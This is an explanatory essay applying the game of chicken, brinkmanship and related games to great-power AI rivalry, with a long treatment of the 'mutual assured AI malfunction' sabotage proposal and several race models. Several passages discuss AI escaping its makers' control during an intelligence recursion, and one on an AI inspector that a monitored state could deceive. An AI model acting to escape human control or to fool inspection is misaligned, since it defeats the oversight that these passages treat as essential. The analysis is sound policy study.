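# Chicken, Brinkmanship and Mutual Sabotage as Models of Great-Power AI Rivalry

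## What is a game of chicken, and what is brinkmanship?

The game of chicken is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Two players each most want the other to give way, and the worst result for both is that neither does. Brinkmanship is one way of playing such a game. A side deliberately raises a shared risk of disaster, which neither side fully controls, to make the other back down. Both ideas entered political writing during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear weapons. Some strategists now apply them to the rivalry between the United States and China over advanced AI. In the best-known version, a 2025 proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, each state holds back from a bid for sole dominance because its rivals would otherwise sabotage the attempt. The question is whether rivals can restrain each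 other by threatening each other's AI projects.

### The two drivers

The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1959) gave the game its most famous political use in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, where he described it as a sport of "youthful degenerates". Two drivers drive very fast cars towards each other from opposite ends of a long straight road. Each must keep the wheels of one side on the white line down the middle. If one driver swerves, the other shouts "Chicken!" as he passes, and the one who swerved is held in contempt. If neither swerves, they collide.

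Russell thought the governments of East and West were playing the same game under the name "brinkmanship," the term John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, used for his policy. Unlike the boys, who risked only themselves, the statesmen risked hundreds of millions of lives, yet each side saw wisdom and courage in its own leaders and blamed only the other's. Russell predicted that the two sides might play a few times without harm, but that sooner or later loss of face would seem worse than annihilation and neither would swerve.

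Russell, a campaigner against nuclear war, meant the comparison as satire, and it leaves out whatever the statesmen were quarrelling over. His drivers lose only their pride by swerving. A state that backs down in a crisis may lose territory, allies or security, and a useful model has to account for those losses. Political scientists used game theory to build one. Glenn Snyder's 1971 article on "prisoner's dilemma" and "chicken" models in international politics compared the two games.

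### The payoffs and the equilibria

Each side in chicken can yield or stand firm, giving four possible results. The payoffs are usually labeled with letters from the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines as T for temptation, R for reward, S for sucker and P for punishment. In chicken, T is the payoff for winning, R for both yielding, S for yielding alone and P for the crash. Each cell below gives the first side's payoff and then the rival's, with example numbers in brackets.

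| | Rival yields | Rival stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| First side yields | R, R (0, 0) | S, T (−1, 1) |
| First side stands firm | T, S (1, −1) | P, P (−10, −10) |

What makes this chicken is the order T > R > S > P. Yielding alone is bad, but crashing is worse.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Chicken has two obvious ones, and in each, one side stands firm while the other yields. If the rival stands firm, a side should yield, because yielding has a payoff of −1 and crashing has a payoff of −10. If the rival yields, a side should stand firm, because standing firm has a payoff of 1 and yielding has a payoff of 0. Mutual yielding is therefore unstable, because each side would want to stand firm once it felt sure that the other would yield.

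There is also a third equilibrium, in which each side stands firm with some probability p. For neither to have a reason to change, yielding and standing firm must pay the same on average:

(1 − p)R + pS = (1 − p)T + pP

Solving for p gives

p = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P))

With the example numbers, each side stands firm with probability 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Both stand firm and crash 1% of the time (10% × 10%).

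Governments do not choose at random, so the 10% makes more sense as a threshold of belief. A side does best to stand firm if it thinks the chance of its rival standing firm is below 10%, and to yield if it thinks the chance is higher. Because each side's best move depends on its guess about the other, both have a reason to influence the other's guess.

In the third equilibrium each side can expect −0.1, slightly worse than the 0 it would get if both yielded. If a fair coin toss settled who yields, each side would average 0 with no risk of a crash. Neither would gain by ignoring the result, because the loser expects the winner to drive straight and the winner expects the loser to swerve. Any other signal that both sides can see and accept would work too. Biologists call chicken the hawk–dove game, and they find that when two animals contest a territory, the occupant usually fights and the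 intruder usually retreats. The opposite custom would be just as stable, and in one species of spider the occupant leaves. States might likewise use a border or an old agreement, provided that both interpret it the same way.

Surprisingly, a worse crash does less damage on average. If P is −100 instead of −10, each side stands firm only 1% of the time, so a crash occurs once in 10,000 plays and the average damage from crashes falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz took a similar view of nuclear states in 1990, arguing that the probability of war between them "approaches zero" as its costs rise. *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, an account of this field, objects that chicken assumes conflict is the worst result for both sides, so the optimistic conclusion is built into the game. Theorists of Waltz's school see accidental war as the gravest remaining danger, and the table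 above does not include accidents.

### Two neighbouring games

Chicken is easy to confuse with two other games that label their outcomes with the same four letters. The games differ only in how players rank those outcomes, but the ranking changes what a threat can achieve.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Stable results without randomising |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One side yields and the other stands firm |
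| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both defect |
| Trust dilemma | R > T > P > S | Both show restraint, or both race |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor offers two prisoners in separate cells the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both keep silent, both get token sentences. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, but when both confess, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated by keeping silent. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, a textbook supplement, derives chicken from this game by swapping each player's two least preferred outcomes, so that the worst result for a player is that neither cooperates, rather than being the only one to cooperate.

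That swap changes how much each player needs to know. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a prisoner needs only his own payoffs to see that he should confess. A driver in chicken has to judge what the other driver will do. Bluff and reputation therefore matter a great deal in chicken but hardly at all in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

The trust dilemma, or stag hunt, comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If every hunter keeps his post, the group catches a stag and everyone eats well. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets the rabbit but ruins the hunt for the rest. He would rather have his share of the stag, so he leaves only if he suspects that the others will leave first. For states, the stag might be disarmament that everyone honours, and the rabbit an arsenal kept while others disarm. Unlike in the other two games, mutual restraint is stable here.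 A mutual race is also stable, and which outcome the players reach depends on how much they trust each other.

A threat to race whenever the rival races has a different effect in each game. In a trust dilemma, both sides would be content to hold back but need reassurance that the other will too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the threat changes nothing because each side would race anyway, and only a further penalty could change the result. In chicken, fear of the crash can be enough to make one side yield, but the game does not determine which one.

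### Deterrence, credibility and brinkmanship

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making the expected result unattractive. Compellence means using threats to make a rival do something, or stop something it is already doing. Warning a rival not to start a large AI training run is deterrence, while demanding that it shut down a run already under way is compellence. The rival can obey that demand only by visibly backing down.

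Strategists also distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an act fail, from deterrence by punishment, which harms whoever commits it. Malicious code that ruins a rival's training run would deny the rival its new model, while a retaliatory attack on its power grid would be punishment. The distinction matters for mutual sabotage because denial can work even against a rival that does not mind being hurt, so long as the sabotage succeeds.

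Either way, the threat must be credible, meaning that the target must believe the other side would carry it out. This is hard in Chicken because, if the rival stands firm, the side that threatened to crash loses 1 by yielding and 10 by crashing. A reasonable player would yield, so a rival who knows this can ignore the threat. One remedy is for the threatening side to remove its own option to yield. A driver who tears out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, and can prove it by waving the wheel at the other car. The economist Thomas Schelling made such self-binding moves famous.

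Brinkmanship is another remedy. A side creates some chance of disaster and lets that chance grow, instead of threatening certain disaster, which nobody would choose. Adlai Stevenson, Dulles's Democratic critic, coined the word in 1956. The payoff table leaves out the chance of a disaster that neither side chooses. The "chickie run" in the film *Rebel Without a Cause* shows such a disaster, when one boy means to jump clear of his car but cannot get out in time and dies.

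A threat can make a rival concede even if it carries only a partial risk of disaster. Suppose two sides are locked in a crisis and one is considering giving up. In the example, its payoff is −1 if it concedes now, 1 if it holds on and the other side concedes first, and −10 if it holds on and the crisis gets out of control before then. If q is the chance of disaster, the expected payoff from holding on is (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q. This falls below −1 once q passes 2/11, about 18%, so a risk of roughly one in five is enough to make conceding the better choice.

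The side raising the risk faces it too. If its payoffs are the same as its rival's, its limit is also 18%. The side that would lose more by yielding has the advantage, because it can tolerate more risk. A state that would lose 5 by yielding, where its rival would lose 1, can tolerate a risk of up to 6/11, about 55%. Each side therefore wants the other to think it has a lot at stake, whether or not it does. Even a contest between two careful governments can end in the disaster both were threatening, because the threat works only if the danger is real.

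### Why a rival's superintelligence would raise the stakes

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though researchers have no agreed definition, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes. This preprint, which applies game theory to a possible moratorium, distinguishes three results for a state in a race to build superintelligence. The state may win safely, its rival may win safely, or one or both may rush, lose control of the system and bring ruin on everyone. A state has more to fear from its rival's safe win when coming first is worth more. The preprint lets that value range from nothing to winner-takes-all, depending on how hostile the two states are, how far the benefits spill over to the loser and how quickly a lead in AI becomes a military lead. The loser may still share in new medicines and cheaper goods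 if the value is low, but it becomes subordinate to the winner if the race is winner-takes-all.

Nobody knows which end is closer to the truth. In separate work with Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Leonard Dung, a co-author of the preprint, has challenged the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. But fear of subordination can shape a government's policy as long as the government thinks subordination is possible. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that a pause by the United States alone would hand "an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, it cited a roadmap towards superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, from Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

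Such fears and hopes change the payoffs in ways that make a crash more likely. If the prize T rises from 1 to 5 and the other example numbers stay the same, each side in the third equilibrium stands firm 36% of the time, and crashes occur in about 13% of plays, up from 1%. If T stays at 1 but S falls from −1 to −9, so that losing is almost as bad as crashing, each side stands firm half the time and a quarter of plays end in a crash.

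Loss of control has the opposite effect. Roussel and colleagues treat it as a harm to both the developer and its rival, and they allow it to exceed the whole value of winning. A government that believes this has more reason to swerve. In an AI rivalry, the crash could therefore be either AI escaping its makers' control or a war that starts with sabotage, and a government may fear one far more than the other.

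Much then depends on whether the leaders on both sides rank the crash below defeat. Russell predicted that loss of face would one day feel worse than annihilation, which in this notation means that S falls below P. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the prospect of a crash no longer gives either side a reason to swerve.

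## What does the "mutual assured AI malfunction" proposal say?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that a state seeking sole dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and calls the sabotage "maiming". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models.

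MAIM is the deterrence part of a wider plan set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper also calls for keeping dangerous AI, and the chips that run it, away from terrorists, because threats may not reliably restrain them. It recommends that the United States make more AI chips at home, in case China invades Taiwan and cuts off the supply.

### Why rivals would want to stop the project

The Center for AI Safety summarises the argument's opening dilemma in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the state could use it against its rivals. If the state loses control, every state is in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to interfere without knowing which will happen.

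The argument therefore does not require governments to agree about how dangerous AI is. A Chinese official who thinks loss of control is science fiction still has reason to fear American success. But the argument will not persuade an official who doubts that anyone can build superintelligence.

A controlled superintelligence would be dangerous mainly because it could undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said AI might find submarines hidden in the oceans, track mobile missile launchers, or design missile defences good enough to blunt a retaliatory strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put less weight on any particular weapon in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They expect the decisive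 advantage to come from developing and fielding each new weapon sooner than anyone else. They add that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

Hendrycks (2025) wrote in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post introducing the paper, that total dominance would probably require undermining mutual assured destruction, which he called "a high bar".

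Both dangers become more pressing with an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks gave Frazier a rough example. OpenAI might have about 200 researchers, but if one AI could do the same work, the company could run 100,000 copies around the clock at 100 times human speed. In theory that equals ten million researchers, although the real gain would be smaller if the chips needed for experiments ran short. Humans could supervise such a process only thinly, so they could plausibly lose control. It could also turn a small lead into a decisive one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who criticized the proposal, doubted that either country could pull far ahead when American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could open the gap quickly. If they are wrong, a rival has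 much less reason to take the risks of sabotage.

### The alternatives the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues consider other strategies before settling on deterrence. They dismiss a hands-off policy, with no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models, because it would leave dangerous capabilities available to anyone. They discuss a voluntary moratorium and a bid for monopoly at greater length.

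Under a moratorium, states would stop developing AI either at once or when tests showed that it had some hazardous ability, such as skilled hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that militaries want exactly those abilities. Even if two rival governments signed a treaty, neither could check that the other was obeying it, and each would keep working in case the other was doing so in secret. The objection is more to unenforced promises than to restraint, since the paper's own strategy is meant to postpone superintelligence through the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja write that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt without a robust way to detect and block violations.

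A bid for monopoly would be the opposite course. The United States would gather its best researchers and a vast supply of chips into a secret "AI Manhattan Project", reach superintelligence first and dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks told Frazier that the project could not be kept secret, since a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert would be visible to satellites and people would notice several hundred leading researchers going missing. He also thought the American lead had shrunk too much for the plan to be safe. Many of the researchers have family in rival countries, and many could not get a security clearance.

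*Superintelligence Strategy* objects to a monopoly plan mainly because rivals would try to stop it. The plan assumes that China would accept either permanent subordination or a serious risk of extinction without trying to prevent it. This objection depends on the paper's own prediction that states will resort to sabotage. The narrowing lead and the staffing problem count against a monopoly project even if no rival attacks it.

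### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder for AI projects, a list of increasingly severe hostile actions that runs from spying to war.

| Rung | What the rival does | What the target probably notices |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathers information about the project | Often nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly damages the AI, its training or its hardware | A disappointing result that may look like an accident |
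| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts a data centre or the services it relies on | A hostile act |
| Kinetic attack | Destroys facilities by physical force | An armed attack |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | A wider conflict |

The lower rungs would ideally make the higher ones unnecessary. Espionage would show a state whether a project is dangerous, and covert sabotage could slow the project without a public confrontation. The proposal therefore calls for states to get better at cyberattacks on AI projects, so that they don't have to bomb them. Hendrycks told Frazier that kinetic strikes would be "pretty needless". But a commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argued that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there are dozens of major data-centre campuses. If that is right, a state determined to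 stop a project would have to climb to the higher rungs.

States can also use the ladder to communicate. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine a state that keeps racing despite warnings, whose rivals would respond with escalating interventions to convey their growing discomfort and their willingness to go further. Covert sabotage conveys this badly, because a victim who blames a software bug doesn't know it has been warned. A state at this point on the ladder has to choose between concealing its role and making a threat.

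### Is this already the situation?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default, not just a regime that states could set up. They argue that rivals have a motive to stop a bid for dominance, and that large AI projects are easy to find and hard to protect. They say states don't need a treaty, only a shared recognition that they are already in this position.

Hendrycks and Khoja support the claim mostly with evidence that AI projects are vulnerable. They point out that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. They also say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years, although a blockade would not affect chips already running.

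Governments may not act on these facts. Hendrycks told Frazier in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think China was paying attention to the idea yet. He expected leaders to take it seriously once AI became more prominent. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter cited the writer Robert Wright's point that, on current projections, a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American projects. The reader asked why none apparently was, and wondered whether rivals expected their spying to give them the upper hand. Hendrycks's remarks suggest a different answer, that governments did not yet believe in the danger. In that case deterrence was not working yet either, because a threat restrains only those who perceive it.

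By September, Hendrycks and Khoja were describing the default in darker terms, as "unstructured preemption", in which states attack one another's projects without agreed limits. They said that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate, and presented MAIM as a way to make the situation more stable. This later version leaves governments with much more to do than the claim that mutual vulnerability already keeps the peace.

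### The case against burying data centres

A state might try to escape the regime by hardening its facilities and software against sabotage, most obviously by building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving less money for chips. It is also difficult to cool an enormous computer below ground and to replace its chips when better ones arrive. Rivals could sabotage the site during the long construction, recruit insiders, or threaten something unrelated to AI.

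Securing the people and the software would also have serious drawbacks. Hendrycks told Frazier that to keep out a superpower's spies, a company might have to dismiss Chinese nationals and require security clearances for everyone else, which would wreck its workforce. He prefers security strong enough to stop terrorists but not a rival superpower.

Commenters on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* doubted that a state would stay at this halfway point. One argued that any state that wanted to be first would put its computers deep underground and disconnect them from outside networks. Another thought that ordinary security improvements would also gradually make projects secure even against superpowers, especially as AI makes it cheaper to write secure software. The paper's cost argument is strongest against a state in a close race, which cannot spare several years, and weaker against one that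 expects a long race or started digging early.

### Measures to keep the regime stable

Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the Cold War, when mutual vulnerability had to be maintained. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, since a side that could block a retaliatory strike might be tempted to attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that neither side will harden its AI projects against sabotage. Even a rumour of a fortified data centre could alarm a rival into acting early.

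The proposal also calls for each side to explain its escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It would keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes and extremist groups, because a clear ladder would have no effect on them.

Under the proposal, new data centres should be built in remote places. This follows the nuclear planning principle of city avoidance, under which each side aimed its missiles at military bases instead of cities. Hendrycks told Frazier that the principle also applies to electricity, because a state could disable a data centre by disabling the power plant beside it, and this would be far more provocative if the plant also served a city.

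Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services, and the threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to demand them. Hendrycks compared the idea to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft observe their territory from the air. AI systems might eventually do some of the inspecting. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* describes an AI inspector that would read a project's code and report only whether it complies, without revealing any secrets. One commenter saw a serious weakness in this, because the state under inspection would probably know how the inspector works and would control everything it reads, so it could prepare a deception in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the technology is speculative.

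Joint off-switches would go further by letting rivals halt a dangerous project without attacking it, but they would require far more trust than an agreement on where to build.

These measures require unusual restraint, because each state must leave its most valuable technology open to attack and believe that its rival is doing the same.

### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Hendrycks said he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD, and he and Khoja call the parallel a teaching device. Under MAD, each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, and threatens to do so in retaliation. Under MAIM, a state acts before any attack, because it sees a rival's project as an imminent threat to its survival. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Many strategists would call it prevention, since the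 aim is to stop a rival from gaining a future capability.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM therefore does not require a state to have weapons that can survive a first strike. It also does not require a state to know who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of losing the project can discourage the state whoever is responsible. In the terms of the previous section, MAIM relies mainly on denial, whereas MAD relies on punishment.

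Anonymity is harder to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. A state can ruin a project through anonymous sabotage, but it cannot use sabotage to demand inspections, or to show that it will go further, unless the target knows who is responsible. The simplest form of MAIM can therefore work without attribution, but the more cooperative form, with its escalation ladders and negotiations, probably needs it.

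A nuclear power can be nearly certain that an attack on another would bring devastating retaliation, because no first strike could destroy every silo and submarine. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* noted that no one can be as sure of disabling an AI project. The rival may have improved its cybersecurity or found a way to manage with fewer data centres.

Perhaps for this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues do not mean MAIM to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that it can hold for "some years" while states build a system of verification. The original paper's way out is a slow intelligence recursion under joint supervision. Hendrycks told Frazier that rivals might accept such a project if it were multilateral and shared its benefits clearly. MAIM therefore aims to delay superintelligence until rivals can agree on how to build it.

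### Red lines and ambiguity

Critics complained that the original paper did not say clearly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that it did, and named intelligence recursion as the red line. If a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation without human direction, they wrote, disruption would clearly be justified. AI that helps human researchers would not cross the line. But people could direct less and less of the work over a long period between those two cases, and the definition does not settle when in that period a rival should act.

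Hendrycks and Khoja think that some vagueness is useful. They note that American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. They also mention that laws work well with vague words like "reasonable". But they think a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, would be too vague to guide anyone.

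The power-grid example supports them only weakly. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American grid, but there are other possible reasons. Hendrycks himself told Frazier that economic interdependence makes such attacks unattractive. A city losing power is also much easier to detect than researchers in a distant laboratory ceasing to supervise their AI. Jason Ross Arnold raises this detection problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

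### Prediction and recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that capable states will threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, and will carry out the threat if they have to. It also recommends that states prepare by improving their means of sabotage, explaining their escalation ladders, leaving their own projects exposed to sabotage and negotiating inspections.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks, but their wording has not always made this clear. The paper says that threatened states "may threaten to sabotage" rival projects, while the summary in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* says that they "may preventively sabotage" them. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety openly promotes the strategy as a whole, and quoted a supporter who urged policymakers to "put this strategy into action". Hendrycks and Khoja also went beyond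 prediction, arguing that a bid for dominance can count as an act of war and that sabotage can be a proportionate response.

The curator who promoted Hendrycks's post on the forum admired its candour but objected that it kept describing what its authors wanted as inevitable, which he feared was an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. His concern has some merit. If officials in Washington and Beijing read that every rational state will prepare to sabotage its rivals, they may start preparing because they expect the other side to.

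The recommendation could fail even if the prediction is correct, because states that threaten one another's projects might still refuse to leave their own unprotected. The prediction could also be wrong, since governments might doubt that superintelligence is near or consider an attack on a nuclear power too dangerous. In that case, building up the means of sabotage would create a new danger.

This matters most for how Hendrycks and Khoja answer the charge that their policy would bring on a war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, warned that states might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agreed about the risk but blamed it on the race for superintelligence, which they think would push states towards sabotage whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. That answer works only if their prediction is correct. Some critics also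 doubt that a determined state would stop racing under threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the policy would still slow that state down by forcing it to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

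## Is the AI race a game of chicken or a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether a state should threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project depends partly on what kind of race the threat is meant to stop. People who want the United States to race usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. This description is correct if a shared catastrophe would be little worse than losing. If the catastrophe would be much worse, the race can become a game of chicken, a trust dilemma, or a situation in which neither side wants to race.

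### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or hold back. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and mutual restraint 0.5. In a catastrophe, both states lose control of the technology and each gets −C, where C is the severity of the disaster. If only one side races, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, and otherwise the racer wins. If both race, they hurry and the chance rises to 40%, but if they avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win.

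The expected payoffs, in the notation of the first section, are:

T (racing alone) = 0.85 − 0.15C

R (both holding back) = 0.5

S (holding back alone) = −0.15C

P (both racing) = 0.3 − 0.4C

| C | Risk if both race | T | R | S | P | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 40% | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.50 | Chicken |
| 3 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −0.90 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |
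| 4 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.60 | −0.40 | Trust dilemma |

When C is 1, a state facing a racer does slightly better by racing too, because an even chance of winning outweighs the extra danger. When C is 2, it does better to hold back against a racer, but it would still race if its rival held back. When C is 3, even racing alone is not worth the risk.

The last row has the worst catastrophe, yet a mutual race is stable again because the second racer adds only five percentage points to the risk. A state that holds back against a racer gives up its chance of winning and gains little safety. Whether a mutual race is stable depends on both how bad the catastrophe is and how much a state can reduce its probability by holding back.

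With the 15% and 40% risks, the game is chicken only if C lies between 1.2 and about 2.3. If mutual restraint is worth exactly halfway between winning and losing, chicken is possible only when the risk if both states race is more than twice the risk if one does. Two independent projects with a 15% risk each would have a combined risk of about 28%, just below the 30% threshold. Chicken therefore requires competition to make each project more dangerous, for example because both sides skip safety tests. It also becomes impossible if the states value coexistence highly enough. With the 15% and 40% risks, no value of C produces chicken if mutual restraint is worth 0.7 instead of 0.5.

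Swerving is also safer in the road game than in the AI race, because one driver's swerve is enough to prevent the collision. A state that holds back from the AI race while its rival continues loses the contest and still faces the 15% risk.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its limits

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, written in 2026 by a philosophy teacher, quotes two versions of the argument for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a state only months behind might be left behind permanently, so either side would be tempted to break an arms control agreement. The commentator Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide, because a state can build nuclear weapons without using them. With advanced AI, he wrote, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action."

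*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, models the dilemma formally. Two countries develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers the harm from misuse, loss of control and great-power conflict.

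If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average by accelerating, and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a trust dilemma, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game, if c is larger. The report's title mentions only one of these two results. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, the gain is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if c is below 2.

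Neither result is a game of chicken, because in chicken a player can reduce the damage by swerving. Here, once one country accelerates, both suffer c whether or not the other does too, so the other would only lower its own chance of coming first by holding back.

Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round and end the game, and until then the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and patient development brings high returns in the meantime. This version could produce chicken if a country gained enough from patient development to stay patient against a rushing rival, yet would still rush against a patient one. But when they analyze whether the threat of a permanent race would sustain an agreement, they assume that a country facing such a race would race too.

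*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contains a similar model in which the chance of doom is the same whether one side races or both do. If W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom passes W / (W + D). This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It reaches 50% only if doom is no worse than winning is good, whereas Ash had claimed that deterrence works only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

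Above the threshold, the game is a trust dilemma. In a reply to a commenter, the author accepted that the result changes if an AI built by the losing side could also cause a catastrophe. A second racer would then add to the danger, and holding back could be the best choice whatever the rival did.

Another commenter doubted that doom must be so much worse than victory. Someone who hoped to shape the whole future might value winning as much as they feared extinction, and a leader might hope that superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. This is a problem for every model in which a state is a single player, because the person who decides whether to race may gain much more from success than the country does.

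### The case for a trust dilemma

Supporters of an AI race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that these beliefs weaken the case for racing. An AI able to defeat the world's strongest militaries would threaten its maker if it escaped control, and rivals who foresaw such an advantage would have reason to attack first. Even a controlled system would give enormous power to the few people running it, which could end democracy in the country that won.

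One of their examples shows why trust matters. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, it should build. The same reasoning favours restraint once inspections or other evidence bring the estimate for China below 10%. A state in this position does not want dominance for itself and races only out of fear of its rival, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

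In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. The printed table fits their argument only if the second number in each cell is the row player's. In the usual order, restraint would be best whatever the rival did. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

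That conclusion depends on how much a state loses if it alone holds back. In the last row of the worked example, which is also a trust dilemma, a state needs to be at least 44% confident that its rival will hold back too. A government that thought it could win a mutual race, and feared permanent subordination if it stayed out, would need more confidence than that.

### Four possible worlds

Roussel and colleagues allow the two states to be unequal. Their model has four variables:

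- the capability gap, meaning how far the front-runner leads;
- the winner's advantage, on a scale from 0 to 1 (winner takes all);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, which makes the outcome of the race harder to predict.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses either to race or to pause and maximise safety. A state that pauses is less likely to reach superintelligence first, but if it does, it does so safely. If a racing state gets there first, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on expert surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51.4% put the chance of very bad outcomes at 10% or more. The surveys support taking the danger seriously, but they do not measure how much of it comes from racing.

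Depending on the four variables, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

| World | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because each would pause whatever the other did |
| Preemption | Both race, and no other result is stable |
| Trust | Both pausing and both racing are stable |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses while the state behind it races |

Under their formulas, states that are level in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1 on their scale) are in Preemption until the cost of catastrophe reaches about 1.6. Trust extends from there to about 8.9, and Safe Harmony lies above that. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the first boundary to about 0.8, because a state is less sure that cutting corners will bring victory. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 has almost the same effect.

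Subversion appears when one state has a large lead. Suppose the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. It is willing to pause, even if its rival races, once the cost passes about 1.4. The state behind it keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Between those two values, the outcome looks like chicken because one state races and the other pauses, but neither can gain by threatening to race, since the capability gap has already determined who will pause.

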